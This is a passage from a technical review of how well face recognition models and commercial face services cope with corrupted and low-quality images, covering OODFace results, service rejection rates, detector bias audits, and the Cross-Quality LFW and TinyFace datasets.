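Noise produces a similar collapse, though it starts earlier. The table shows five models under Gaussian noise on LFW-C.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 98.93% | 98.42% | 96.47% | 91.02% | 81.22% |
| AdaFace | 99.70% | 99.57% | 98.02% | 91.68% | 75.65% |
| ResNet50 | 99.25% | 97.45% | 90.07% | 74.32% | 59.43% |
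| TopoFR | 99.37% | 96.72% | 86.52% | 69.85% | 58.47% |
| ShuffleNet | 97.67% | 93.03% | 80.45% | 60.47% | 52.02% |

ShuffleNet makes about 140 mistakes in 6,000 pairs at level 1 and about 2,880 at level 5, where random guessing would make about 3,000. Most of the accuracy is lost between levels 2 and 4, as the typical change to a pixel's brightness grows from about 31 to 66 on the 0 to 255 scale. If Kang and colleagues re-tuned the threshold for each condition, a score near 50% means no threshold could separate same-person pairs from different-person pairs.

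An average over all five noise levels does not show a curve like this. Kang and colleagues open their paper with an experiment in which "light" Gaussian noise reduces a leading open model's score to 82.2%, but that figure matches TopoFR's average over all five levels. The lightest noise hardly affected TopoFR, which scored 99.37%. Tencent's service found no face in 48.9% of photographs, but that figure is also an average over the five levels, not a result for light noise.

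The point at which accuracy starts to fall is more useful for choosing a model than the average accuracy. Any of these five models, except perhaps ShuffleNet, would work with a camera that never produces noise above level 2. At level 4, only ArcFace and AdaFace would still have accuracy above 90%, which is far too low for most uses.

### Profile faces and video frames

The next table gives each model's clean accuracy and its average accuracy over all 20 corruptions. The AdaFace average on LFW-C is recomputed from the severity tables.

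| Model | Network | Parameters (millions) | LFW clean | LFW-C | CFP-FP clean | CFP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | IResNet50 | 43.6 | 99.83% | 96.77% | 95.45% | 91.35% |
| ArcFace | IR-SE50 | 43.8 | 99.50% | 95.16% | 92.61% | 87.69% |
| TransFace | ViT-S | 86.7 | 99.75% | 94.58% | 94.60% | 88.74% |
| ElasticFace | IResNet100 | 65.2 | 99.80% | 94.43% | 95.69% | 89.46% |
| CosFace-IR | IResNet50 | 43.6 | 99.70% | 93.93% | 94.57% | 88.01% |
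| ArcFace-IR | IResNet50 | 43.6 | 99.67% | 93.30% | 94.47% | 87.92% |
| AM-IR | IResNet50 | 43.6 | 99.18% | 93.03% | 90.44% | 83.37% |
| FaceNet | InceptionResNet | 27.9 | 99.23% | 92.51% | 95.19% | 88.10% |
| TopoFR | ResNet50 | 87.5 | 99.78% | 92.49% | 94.51% | 86.86% |
| MobileFace | MobileFaceNet | 1.2 | 99.43% | 91.50% | 92.37% | 83.45% |
| ResNet50 | ResNet50 | 40.3 | 99.72% | 91.23% | 93.58% | 84.75% |
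| Softmax-IR | IResNet50 | 43.6 | 99.53% | 91.17% | 93.85% | 86.58% |
| SphereFace-IR | IResNet50 | 43.6 | 99.57% | 90.66% | 94.18% | 86.98% |
| ShuffleNet-v2 | ShuffleNetV2 | 1.8 | 99.15% | 89.47% | 88.65% | 79.37% |
| ShuffleNet | ShuffleNetV1 | 1.5 | 99.43% | 88.84% | 91.59% | 80.73% |
| CosFace | Sphere20 | 22.7 | 98.63% | 88.28% | 88.87% | 80.67% |
| MobileNet-v2 | MobileNetV2 | 2.9 | 99.10% | 87.98% | 88.86% | 78.47% |
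| MobileNet | MobileNet | 3.8 | 99.40% | 87.47% | 89.81% | 78.46% |
| SphereFace | Sphere20 | 28.1 | 98.20% | 84.63% | 79.80% | 74.14% |

The average model loses about 8 points under corruption on either dataset, although the pairs in CFP-FP are harder to begin with. AdaFace ranks first on both, but the order below it changes. ArcFace drops from second on LFW-C to seventh on CFP-C, and FaceNet rises from eighth to fourth.

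OODFace's clean CFP-FP scores are lower than those in some of the models' own papers. The clearest example is ElasticFace, which reported 99.80% on LFW and about 98.7% on CFP-FP. In OODFace, the model again scored 99.80% on LFW but only 95.69% on CFP-FP, so the lower score is probably due to different CFP-FP images rather than a different model.

Alignment is the most likely cause. Kang and colleagues aligned the faces themselves, while many researchers download a pre-aligned copy of CFP-FP. Landmarks are hard to place on a face in profile, where one eye and half of the mouth are out of sight. Kim and colleagues' experiment with unaligned faces showed that geometry alone can lower scores on this test by much more than three points. Kang and colleagues attribute the unusual patterns on CFP to "differences in data formats" and do not discuss the gap. If alignment is the cause, the CFP-C scores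 reflect both corruption and some badly aligned faces.

Kang and colleagues report that models had lower clean accuracy on YTF, whose pictures are single video frames, than on the other two datasets, and differed more from one another under corruption. On YTF, ArcFace had the highest clean accuracy and the best results in the data and processing group, while TransFace did best in snow, colour shift and motion blur.

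### Whether clean accuracy predicts robustness

Kang and colleagues conclude that a model's robustness to corruption is "uncorrelated" with its accuracy on clean images, though elsewhere they call the correlation weak. They do find that robustness to appearance variations is correlated with clean accuracy. If robustness to corruption were uncorrelated with clean accuracy, ordinary test scores would not help in choosing a model for corrupted images.

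Their tables do not support this. Across the 19 models, the correlation between clean accuracy on LFW and average accuracy on LFW-C is 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Part of that comes from SphereFace and CosFace, which are at or near the bottom on both measures. Without them, the correlation is about 0.6. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.2 to 0.8, because only 17 models remain, but it excludes zero. For appearance variations the correlation is 0.98, so Kang and colleagues are right that clean accuracy predicts those results better.

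The LFW figure may be low because the clean scores of those 17 models differ by no more than 44 mistakes in 6,000 pairs. Clean scores vary more on CFP-FP, where the correlation between clean and corrupted accuracy is 0.91, or 0.93 without the same two models. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the corrupted average includes mild corruption, which barely changes a picture. But the correlation is still 0.77 at level 5 alone.

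Clean accuracy on CFP-FP predicts robustness on LFW-C slightly better than clean accuracy on LFW does (0.82 against 0.77, or 0.72 against 0.61 without SphereFace and CosFace). A buyer who has only clean test results is therefore better off looking at those from a difficult test, but clean results are still only a rough guide to robustness. TopoFR, for example, has the third-best clean score on LFW but comes ninth on LFW-C, mainly because it does badly on noisy images.

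### Networks and loss functions

Two groups of models in OODFace allow more controlled comparisons. Six models use the CosFace loss with different networks (often called backbones), and five use the IResNet50 network with different losses.

MobileFace, the smallest of the six networks with 1.2 million parameters, did best on LFW-C. It scored 91.50%, against 91.23% for ResNet50, which has 40.3 million. That lead depends on MobileFace's advantage on noisy images. If the five types of noise count as one corruption, ResNet50 leads by 93.7% to 93.6%, and on CFP-C it leads by 1.3 points. Size still doesn't explain much of the difference in accuracy, since MobileNet has three times as many parameters as MobileFace and scored 4 points lower on LFW-C.

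The five losses produced averages from 90.66% to 93.93% on LFW-C. CosFace's loss came first, and Kang and colleagues credit it with separating identities more clearly. But the group contains an accidental check on that explanation. The AM-Softmax loss, which AM-IR uses, and CosFace's loss are the same formula, which two teams published in 2018. Both subtract a fixed margin from the cosine for the correct identity:

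$$s\,(\cos\theta_{y}-m)$$

The two models should therefore perform about equally, unless their settings or training runs differed. But CosFace-IR beats AM-IR by 0.9 points on LFW-C and by 4.6 on CFP-C, while AM-IR is better in strong noise (72.15% against 65.67% at level 5 of Gaussian noise). Kang and colleagues give one score per model, without repeated training runs. Since two models with the same formula can differ this much, a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one loss is more robust than another.

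Changing the network often matters more. SphereFace gains 6.0 points on LFW-C when IResNet50 replaces its original 20-layer network, and CosFace gains 5.6. These gains may have other causes, such as differences in training data, which Kang and colleagues do not list for each model.

### AdaFace's margin and ArcFace's lead in strong noise

AdaFace has the best average on both LFW-C and CFP-C. Minchul Kim, Anil Jain and Xiaoming Liu introduced it in 2022. Large collections of web photographs contain some pictures so poor that nobody could identify the person. If the loss pushes the network to get every hard picture right, the network will learn from irrelevant details in these pictures, such as clothing or the background. To prevent this, AdaFace changes the margin according to an estimate of each picture's quality.

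The estimate comes from the length of the embedding $z$ before the software scales it to 1:

$$q=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\lVert z\rVert-\mu}{\sigma/h},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running values of the mean and standard deviation of embedding lengths during training, $h$ is a constant of 0.33, and "clip" replaces anything outside the range from −1 to 1 with the nearest limit. A long embedding counts as a sign of a good picture. In training, the score for the correct identity is then

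$$s\,\big[\cos(\theta_{y}-mq)-(mq+m)\big]$$

with $m$ set to 0.4. For a poor picture ($q=-1$) this becomes ArcFace's formula, $s\cos(\theta_y+m)$. For a middling one ($q=0$) it becomes CosFace's. For a good picture ($q=1$) the angular margin is negative, and the loss subtracts a larger fixed amount instead.

The effect on training appears when one asks how strongly the score responds to a small change in $\cos\theta_y$. Leaving out the constant $s$, the answer is

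$$\frac{\sin(\theta_{y}-mq)}{\sin\theta_{y}}$$

For a poor picture, this factor is 1.60 when the embedding is 30 degrees from its identity's direction and 0.85 when it is 100 degrees away. For a good picture, the factors at those angles are 0.25 and 0.99. The complete update also depends on how wrong the network's current answer is, but the margin shifts training towards hard, clear pictures and away from hard, poor-quality ones.

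The method depends on embedding length being a fair guide to quality. In *FROQ*, a method for scoring the quality of face images, Babnik, Jain and colleagues (2025) make a similar assumption about the network's internal layers. They reason that networks learn from medium- to high-quality images, so their filters respond more strongly to good ones. They use only the layers whose responses best match a separate estimate of quality on a small set of images.

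AdaFace's good results may come from its training as well as its margin. Its developers trained it on pictures that they had randomly cropped, reduced in resolution or altered in brightness and contrast. That could explain why it does so well with low contrast and with pixelation, where it scored 99.77% at level 5. OODFace does not include a version of AdaFace with the same training but an ordinary margin, so its results cannot separate the two effects.

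On LFW-C, ArcFace overtakes AdaFace in all five types of noise at level 5, the highest, leading by 5.6 points in Gaussian noise and 9.1 in shot noise. AdaFace leads in every type at levels 1 to 3, and at level 4 ArcFace leads only in shot and salt-and-pepper noise. On CFP-C at level 5, AdaFace leads in speckle noise, and ArcFace leads in the other four types by only 1 to 4 points.

The summary table for LFW-C makes ArcFace's advantage look broader than this. It shows ArcFace 3.2 points ahead of AdaFace in the data and processing group, but the severity tables show a lead of only 0.1 points. The two sets of AdaFace figures differ most for noise, blur and fog. None of the other 18 models has such a discrepancy in its average, and Kang and colleagues do not explain AdaFace's.

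ArcFace's strength in noise is more likely to come from its network or training than from its angular margin loss, the explanation OODFace gives. ArcFace-IR uses the same loss on a different network, but at level 5 of Gaussian noise it scored 63.65%, against 81.22% for ArcFace. ArcFace's network, IR-SE50, contains squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which turn whole groups of internal signals up or down depending on the picture. These might suppress signals that consist mostly of noise, but no comparison in OODFace isolates their effect.

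AdaFace's margin may also explain why the model does best in moderate noise but falls behind in extreme noise. The margin gives less weight in training to images that are both hard to recognize and low in quality, so AdaFace may have learned little about the worst ones, though this is speculation.

### Why noise does so much harm

A face recognition network begins with small filters that compare neighbouring pixels. On a smooth cheek, neighbours differ by only a few grey levels. Gaussian noise at level 1 changes each pixel by about 20, so the difference between two neighbours typically changes by almost 30. The filters respond to these false differences as they would to real texture, and later layers build the embedding from those responses.

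Kang and colleagues explain more specifically that models rely too much on "high-frequency phase". High frequencies are the parts of a picture that change quickly from one pixel to the next, such as eyelashes and skin texture, while low frequencies are gradual changes, such as the shading of a cheek. Phase describes where the light and dark parts of each pattern fall, and so where the edges are. Their evidence is a t-SNE plot of embeddings before and after corruption, which reduces the embeddings to two dimensions so that a reader can see which ones are close together. The plot can show that corruption moved the embeddings, but not which frequencies caused the change.

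Other results in OODFace count against a strong version of this explanation. If the models depended on fine detail, removing it should greatly reduce their accuracy. Pixelation at level 5 reduces a 112-pixel face to 28 pixels across, which removes patterns that repeat more often than about every 8 pixels. The median model still scored 96.7%, and JPEG compression, which also discards fine detail, did little harm. The models evidently don't need the finest detail to recognise most faces, although random detail can still cause errors.

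A preference for high frequencies also can't fully explain the damage from low contrast. Reducing the contrast weakens coarse and fine patterns by the same proportion, yet at level 5 it damages the median model about as much as shot noise does.

A simpler explanation is that the models were trained on too few such pictures. *Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (Wang, Zhang and Lin, 2025) describes an earlier study by Pei and colleagues, which found that general image classifiers became much less accurate when the damage in the test pictures differed from that in the training pictures. The same could be true of face recognition models. A network that has rarely seen noise is unlikely to learn to average it out, and one that has always seen normal contrast may not respond to very faint edges. This would also explain why JPEG compression does so little harm, since most photographs on the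 web are JPEG files.

If the problem is a lack of training on such images, much of the information should still be present in a noisy picture, and a rough calculation suggests that it is. At level 5 of Gaussian noise, averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels would reduce the standard deviation from 0.38 to about 0.095, close to level 1, and leave a face 28 pixels across. The median model scores 98.9% with level 1 noise and 96.7% with 28-pixel faces, but only 59.4% with level 5 noise. The combination of mild noise and small faces would be harder than either alone, and the strongest noise also turns many pixels pure black or white, which averaging cannot fully repair. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the networks fail to use much of the remaining information. Restoration software also recovered part of the lost accuracy for most models.

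Researchers could test this by training two copies of one network on the same faces, adding noise to the pictures for only one copy. If the copy trained with noise kept its accuracy at levels 4 and 5, a lack of noisy training images would be the main cause. If both copies lost most of their accuracy, the noise would probably have destroyed the information needed to recognize the faces.

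## What corruption does to commercial face services

Many companies send photographs to a cloud service instead of running their own face recognition models. The service finds the faces, compares them and returns a similarity score. In tests published in December 2024, Kang and colleagues ran LFW-C through three such services, from Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud business), iFLYTEK and Tencent. On the clean LFW pairs, the services scored 99.65%, 97.99% and 99.75% and rejected none. On the corrupted pairs, they gave few wrong answers but often gave no answer, reporting that they had found no face.

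### Scoring a service that may not answer

Kang and colleagues use three measures. The rejection rate is the share of pairs for which the service returns no comparison. Accepted-sample accuracy is the share of right answers among the pairs it does compare. Actual accuracy is the share of right answers among all pairs, so it treats every rejection as a mistake. The three are connected:

$$\text{actual accuracy}=(1-\text{rejection rate})\times\text{accepted-sample accuracy}$$

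Under Gaussian noise, Tencent's service rejected 48.87% of pairs and was right on 95.94% of the rest, so its actual accuracy was 0.5113 × 95.94%, or 49.05%. Out of 10,000 comparisons, that means 4,887 without an answer, 4,905 right answers and 208 wrong ones.

Kang and colleagues describe the 48.9% as a share of images, but the multiplication makes sense only if it is a share of pairs. A service can't compare a pair if it misses either face. If it misses faces independently, then rejecting 48.87% of pairs means missing the face in about 28% of single photographs.

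The table gives each service's averages over the five severity levels, starting with the corruptions that caused the most rejections.

| Corruption | Rejected: Aliyun | Rejected: iFLYTEK | Rejected: Tencent | Right if accepted: Aliyun | Right if accepted: iFLYTEK | Right if accepted: Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 100.00% | 98.95% | 86.03% | none accepted | 90.48% | 66.59% |
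| Shot noise | 93.74% | 84.76% | 63.05% | 97.06% | 88.04% | 93.62% |
| Gaussian noise | 89.96% | 71.75% | 48.87% | 99.17% | 91.65% | 95.94% |
| Speckle noise | 81.10% | 72.85% | 49.06% | 99.12% | 91.31% | 96.29% |
| Impulse noise | 84.01% | 58.37% | 33.47% | 99.37% | 93.21% | 97.01% |
| Frost | 62.80% | 39.99% | 19.35% | 99.06% | 92.31% | 97.95% |
| Random occlusion | 39.91% | 29.54% | 40.36% | 97.86% | 86.87% | 98.77% |
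| Fog | 44.27% | 7.36% | 17.11% | 99.22% | 92.15% | 97.60% |
| Reduced contrast | 35.01% | 17.91% | 4.58% | 99.79% | 96.27% | 99.33% |
| Snow | 24.12% | 12.68% | 14.38% | 99.43% | 93.32% | 98.75% |
| Facial distortion | 12.71% | 13.45% | 7.84% | 98.03% | 87.96% | 96.81% |
| Spatter | 12.49% | 3.36% | 3.18% | 99.73% | 94.65% | 99.33% |
| Defocus blur | 9.55% | 1.20% | 5.60% | 98.58% | 88.56% | 96.79% |
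| Colour shift | 7.59% | 0.38% | 0.85% | 99.78% | 97.31% | 99.71% |
| Motion blur | 4.26% | 0.60% | 1.20% | 99.39% | 93.62% | 98.90% |
| Zoom blur | 1.12% | 0.03% | 2.76% | 99.70% | 96.54% | 99.36% |
| Brightness | 2.02% | 0.23% | 0.67% | 99.73% | 96.48% | 99.60% |
| JPEG compression | 0.54% | 0.03% | 0.13% | 99.71% | 96.30% | 99.56% |
| Saturation | 0.43% | 0.12% | 0.13% | 99.82% | 97.56% | 99.72% |
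| Pixelation | 0.55% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 99.75% | 96.45% | 99.63% |

Noise harms the commercial services most, as it did the open models. Across the five types of noise, Aliyun rejected an average of 90% of pairs, iFLYTEK 77% and Tencent 56%. On the other fifteen corruptions, the averages were 17%, 8% and 8%.

Apart from noise, the services have different weak points. Fog made Aliyun reject 44% of pairs and iFLYTEK only 7%. Tencent performed best under low contrast but rejected 40% of pairs when ellipses covered part of the face. None of the three rejected any faces that Kang and colleagues had edited to change age, expression or accessories.

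### Mostly silence, few mistakes

Averaged over all 20 corruptions, the outcomes divide as follows. The share of wrong answers is whatever remains after subtracting rejections and right answers.

| Outcome | Aliyun | iFLYTEK | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer (rejection rate) | 35.31% | 25.68% | 19.94% |
| Right answer (actual accuracy) | 64.27% | 69.72% | 78.61% |
| Wrong answer | 0.42% | 4.60% | 1.45% |

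Aliyun has the lowest actual accuracy of the three services but also the fewest wrong answers. It answered wrongly on 0.35% of the clean pairs, and corruption hardly changed that rate. Nearly all of its loss in accuracy comes from rejections.

Aliyun's published average for accepted-sample accuracy is about five points too low because of one entry in the table. Aliyun accepted no pairs with salt-and-pepper noise, so its accuracy there is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but it is entered in the table as 0.00%. The published averages are 94.47% for Aliyun, 93.29% for iFLYTEK and 96.71% for Tencent, and Kang and colleagues conclude that Tencent did best on this measure too. Without the 0.00% entry, Aliyun's average would be higher than Tencent's.

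The published averages include the clean photographs as well as the corrupted ones. Excluding the clean photographs and salt-and-pepper noise, Aliyun averages 99.17% and Tencent 98.14%. Aliyun scores higher than Tencent on 18 of the remaining 19 corruptions, and lower only on random occlusion. Dividing a service's total correct answers by its total answers avoids the problem altogether, and gives 99.35% for Aliyun, 98.19% for Tencent and 93.81% for iFLYTEK.

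Some of the other entries rest on few answers. Under salt-and-pepper noise, iFLYTEK's 90.48% comes from about 315 pairs out of 30,000.

Kang and colleagues point out that a high rejection rate inflates a service's accuracy on the pairs it accepts, because those pairs are probably the easiest. High accuracy on accepted pairs therefore doesn't show that a service can recognize damaged faces. Aliyun's 99.17% under Gaussian noise, for instance, covers only the tenth of pairs that it accepted, most of which probably had mild noise.

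### Why the services and the open models need separate rankings

On LFW-C, every open model averaged at least 84.6% accuracy, while the best commercial service had an actual accuracy of 78.6%. Only the services had to find each face in the corrupted picture, so this gap doesn't show that the open models are better.

The two kinds of software also have different baseline scores. An open model that only guesses still scores about 50%, while a service that never returns an answer scores zero. This is largely why ShuffleNet's 59.5% under salt-and-pepper noise looks so much better than Tencent's 9.3%.

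One way to remove this second difference is to score each rejection as a random guess, worth half a point. The services' averages then rise to 81.9% for Aliyun, 82.6% for iFLYTEK and 88.6% for Tencent, which overlap with the averages of the weaker open models. These figures still include the services' detection failures. To compare the services and the open models fairly, a tester would have to run an open detector on the corrupted photographs and count its misses against the open models.

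The services look much stronger when face detection mostly works. Under defocus blur, Tencent rejected only 5.6% of pairs. Even with those counted as mistakes, its accuracy was 91.4%, higher than that of nearly all the open models.

### When a refusal is a failure and when it is a safeguard

Kang and colleagues call the rejections "catastrophic failures". The term fits one of their opening examples, a resident who can't get into an apartment building because it is snowing. The resident is locked out whether the result is "no face found" or "wrong person".

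But half of the LFW pairs show two different people. Actual accuracy also counts it as an error when the software finds no face in one of these pairs, even though the same door would then stay shut to a stranger, as the owner wants.

The operator can also learn from a refusal that something is wrong with the picture, whereas a low score suggests that the picture shows someone else. The user can often try again. If a camera refused a quarter of the pictures taken in falling snow, and each attempt were independent, it would refuse three in a row less than 2% of the time. But frost on the lens will still be there for the next attempt, so the building needs another way to let people in.

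Investigators searching for a criminal suspect may lose a lead because of a refusal, but a false match may send them to an innocent person.

Out of every 100 corrupted pairs, Aliyun refused about 15 more than Tencent and gave about one fewer wrong answer. On these figures, Aliyun is the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as about 15 refusals. iFLYTEK did worse than Tencent on both counts. This comparison assumes that the buyer's cameras produce the same mix of damage as the benchmark, which is heavy on noise. It also treats false matches and false non-matches as equally bad, because the published results don't separate them, but a bank would fear false matches much more.

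Refusals are most useful on pairs that the service would have got wrong. OODFace can't test directly whether the services refuse those pairs, because nobody knows what they would have answered, but there are signs that they often refuse too early or too late.

Aliyun accepted 10% of the Gaussian-noise pairs across five levels. Even if all of these came from level 1, which held a fifth of the pairs, Aliyun refused about half of the pairs at that level. The median open model got 98.9% of level 1 pairs right, though with the faces already aligned. The level 1 pictures evidently still showed enough of the face, and a better detector could probably have used them.

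Tencent, by contrast, rejected too few pictures with salt-and-pepper noise. It answered 14% of the pairs and got a third of those wrong, so a stricter rejection rule would have prevented many errors.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Google in 2021

A service may also refuse some people more often than others. Dooley and colleagues, whose test of face detectors was described earlier, looked for such differences in Amazon Rekognition, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud Platform, and in three academic detectors, MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. They date the experiments to July 2021, so the results describe software that is more than five years old. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021), an earlier paper on the three services alone, dates its experiments to 19 to 29 May 2021. Both papers report 5,066,312 images and a bill of $17,507.55, so they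 probably describe the same run of the commercial services.

The photographs came from four datasets. Adience and UTKFace mostly show one face in the centre of the picture. MIAP contains whole scenes, sometimes with several people. The Casual Conversations Dataset consists of videos of actors, and the researchers took one frame from each video. It is the only one of the four with labels for skin type and lighting. The corruptions were the 15 from ImageNet-C.

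The two papers measure errors differently. The 2021 paper counts an error whenever a service finds a different number of faces in the corrupted picture than in the clean one. It calls this measure the "relative corruption error", which is unrelated to OODFace's measure of the same name. The 2022 paper also checks where the faces are. It divides the area that two rectangles share by the total area they cover, and averages the detector's precision over cut-offs for this ratio from 0.5 to 0.95.

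The simpler count seems adequate. Dooley and colleagues drew rectangles by hand on 772 of the pictures and found a correlation of 0.91 between the count errors and a measure of precision based on their rectangles.

For the most stable combination of service and dataset, the number of faces detected changed in about 7% of corrupted pictures. The commercial detectors as a group were more stable than the academic ones on all four datasets, although one academic detector, MogFace, beat all three services on UTKFace. Google did worse than Microsoft on every dataset but handled noise better, perhaps because it cleans up pictures before detecting faces.

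The worst corruption depended on the dataset. On Adience, noise was the worst for five of the six detectors. On Casual Conversations and MIAP, zoom blur was the worst for all six. It changed Rekognition's face count in 43% of the Casual Conversations pictures, compared with 29% for Gaussian noise. In OODFace, zoom blur led to almost no rejections.

The position of the face in the picture may explain the difference. Zoom blur smears a picture outwards from its centre, so it moves a face near the edge much further than one in the middle. If a face is 100 pixels wide and 300 pixels from the centre, an 11% zoom shifts it by 33 pixels and a 31% zoom by 93, almost its own width. OODFace's aligned faces sit in the middle of a small square, where the same zoom has little effect. A benchmark built from such squares can therefore make a corruption look harmless when it would seriously impair a detector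 in a full scene.

### Differences between groups of people

The 2021 paper gives error rates that are easier to interpret than the later precision scores. They cover the three commercial services together.

| Groups compared | Dataset | Error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Dim and bright lighting | Casual Conversations | 12.5% and 7.8% |
| Darker and lighter skin | Casual Conversations | 9.7% and 8.5% |
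| Masculine and feminine | Adience | 19.8% and 18.8% |
| Masculine and feminine | Casual Conversations | 9.6% and 8.9% |
| Masculine and feminine | MIAP | 15.4% and 13.7% |
| Masculine and feminine | UTKFace | about 9.0% for both |

Lighting made the largest difference. Noise and some weather effects caused many more errors in dim pictures than in bright ones, while many other corruptions did not. There is little evidence on what happens when two problems occur together, and these results provide some, because the dim light was real and the researchers added the corruption afterwards.

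More than half of the gap between skin types probably comes from lighting. According to the image counts in Dooley and colleagues, 36% of the photographs of darker-skinned people were dimly lit, compared with 21% for lighter-skinned people. At the error rates in the table, that imbalance alone would produce about 0.7 points of the 1.2-point gap. Even in the same lighting, the odds of an error were higher for darker skin, by 9% in bright light and 3% in dim light. The gap was much wider among men aged 19 to 45, with 27 errors on darker-skinned men for every 20 on lighter-skinned men.

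Errors also rose with age in every dataset and service. The odds of an error were 31% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest on Adience and 38% higher on MIAP.

In the 2022 paper, masculine-presenting people fared worse in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset, and feminine-presenting people in four. This surprised the researchers, since earlier audits of face recognition had found more errors on women. Dooley and colleagues suggest that hairstyles may make women's heads take up more of the picture, but they had no data to test this. The academic detectors, whose developers had made no attempt at fairness, had gaps about as large as those of the commercial ones.

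Both papers measure only whether a detector's results on a corrupted picture match its results on the clean one, so a person it misses in both doesn't count as an error. A group that the detector often misses even in clean pictures could therefore look unusually robust.

Corruption can also cause errors after a service has found a face. On Casual Conversations, Dooley and colleagues found that Rekognition predicted the wrong gender for 9.1% of the clean pictures and 21.6% of the corrupted ones, and that every type of corruption caused more gender errors than detection errors.

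### A later audit without added corruption

OODFace and the 2021 audit have no services in common and use different measures, so their results can't be compared to determine whether commercial services have become more robust. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) tested five cloud services between October 2022 and July 2024: Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Luxand, Tencent and Verigram. Such tests are rare, partly because NIST tests software that vendors submit, not cloud services.

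They searched the web for recent photographs of 80 celebrities and 2,755 Olympic athletes. Some of the faces in the results belong to other people, so the method uses the services' own scores to work out which faces belong to the same person. To check the method, one researcher spent 200 hours labelling every face by hand, and agreed with the automatic labels on about 99.5% of the celebrities' faces and 97.8% of the athletes'.

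Unlike OODFace, this audit reports the false match rate and the false non-match rate separately, over a range of thresholds. Luxand and Face++ were clearly less accurate than the other three services. All five did worse on the athletes, who were often wearing goggles, grimacing or facing away from the camera. About 10% of the athletes' faces were also less than 64 pixels across. So commercial services are less accurate on difficult photographs, even unaltered ones, though the comparison can't separate the effects of pose, eyewear and image size.

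The two most accurate services, Amazon's and Verigram's, made markedly more errors on Asian women among the celebrities. The pattern differed among the athletes, and Knott and colleagues think the choice of photographs may explain much of it.

The audit can't measure how often the services return no answer, because it kept only photographs in which every service had found exactly one face. Its method also works only if the services are accurate enough to sort the photographs, and Knott and colleagues recommend using hand-labelled photographs instead for very low resolution, surgical masks or large age gaps.

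## Tests on real low-quality photographs and long-distance video

OODFace starts from prepared face images and damages them in one way at a time. Researchers have also tested recognition on faces that were small, blurred or badly lit when the camera recorded them, mainly with the TinyFace, IJB-S and BRIAR datasets. A fourth dataset, Cross-Quality LFW, pairs good photographs with poor ones, most of which are artificial. Models that score above 99% on LFW do much worse on all four.

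### Defects that simulations leave out

A distant camera records less detail of the face. Through the same lens, a face twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels. BRIAR, a US government collection of long-distance video, is meant to include faces 10 to 32 pixels wide, while recognition networks usually take images 112 pixels wide. Software can enlarge a small face to fit, but this adds no detail. Movement, video compression and the steep angle of a camera on a roof or drone may also make the face in the same frame harder to recognize.

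Over hundreds of metres, turbulence in the air distorts the picture. *Restore What Matters* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how turbulence shifts and blurs each part of the image differently, with both effects changing from frame to frame. One eye may appear to move towards the nose while the other stays in place. A standard blur function treats the whole picture alike, so it can't reproduce these effects.

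Real low resolution also seems harder than simulated low resolution. In *Low-Resolution Face Recognition*, Cheng, Zhu and Gong found that models trained on good photographs performed much better on artificially shrunken faces than on faces that were small in the original picture.

### Cross-Quality LFW

*Cross-Quality LFW* (Knoche, Hörman and Rigoll, 2021) tests face recognition on pairs of one good photograph and one poor one. It scores every LFW photograph from 0 to 1 by averaging two automatic measures, the picture's visual quality and how usable the face is. The two photographs in a standard LFW pair differed by only 0.056 on average, so LFW hardly tests unequal quality.

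They first made new pairs from unaltered photographs whose scores differed by at least 0.15. Accuracy barely fell, because LFW contains few very bad pictures. They then blurred some of the photographs with randomly shaped filters and shrank them by a factor of 3 to 16. Faces in LFW are about 112 pixels across, so the shrunken faces are about 7 to 37 pixels across. The final test has 6,000 pairs, the same number as LFW.

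| Model | LFW | Unaltered pairs of unequal quality | Cross-Quality LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.50% | 99.13% | 74.22% |
| MagFace | 99.63% | 99.35% | 76.95% |
| FaceTransformer | 99.70% | 99.35% | 87.90% |
| BT-M | 99.30% | 99.10% | 83.60% |
| ST-M1 | 97.30% | 96.50% | 90.97% |
| ST-M2 | 95.87% | 94.77% | 90.82% |

The last three models were trained to compare images of different resolutions. ST-M1 did best on the degraded pairs, but it made about 162 mistakes on ordinary LFW, where ArcFace made 30. The ranking also depends on the threshold. FaceTransformer beat every other model at very low false match rates, and ST-M1 and ST-M2 led only at more lenient settings. These scores are from 2021, so they are weak evidence about current models.

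### TinyFace

Cheng and colleagues built TinyFace from real small faces by running a face detector on photographs from social media and keeping only faces of at most 32 by 32 pixels. Checking the detections by hand would have taken one person about 280 hours. The dataset has 169,403 faces with an average height of 20 pixels, and 15,975 of them have identity labels, covering 5,139 people.

TinyFace tests identification. The software searches for each of 3,728 probe images in a gallery of about 158,000 faces, most of them unlabelled strangers, and the usual score is the share of searches that rank the right person first (Rank-1). Both the probe and gallery images are low-resolution, so TinyFace doesn't test how well software matches a poor image to a good one.

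The best scores from 2026 are about 76%. Part of the gap from LFW arises because searching a large gallery is harder than judging one pair. But image quality probably accounts for most of the gap, since Cheng and colleagues cite a score of 99.1% on MegaFace, which involves searching among a million strangers but uses images with much larger faces.

TinyFace may also be easier than real surveillance. Its labelled faces come from PIPA, a collection of personal photo albums, so a probe and its match may show the same occasion, with the same light and hairstyle. Dilaver and Riggan (2026), in *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints*, compared models on TinyFace and on SurvFace, which contains faces from real security cameras. One model given extra training on TinyFace scored 99.77% on LFW and 75.80% on TinyFace, but ranked the right person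 first in only 20.47% of searches on SurvFace.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. According to *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026), differences in face alignment alone can change TinyFace results by tens of points.

### IJB-S and BRIAR

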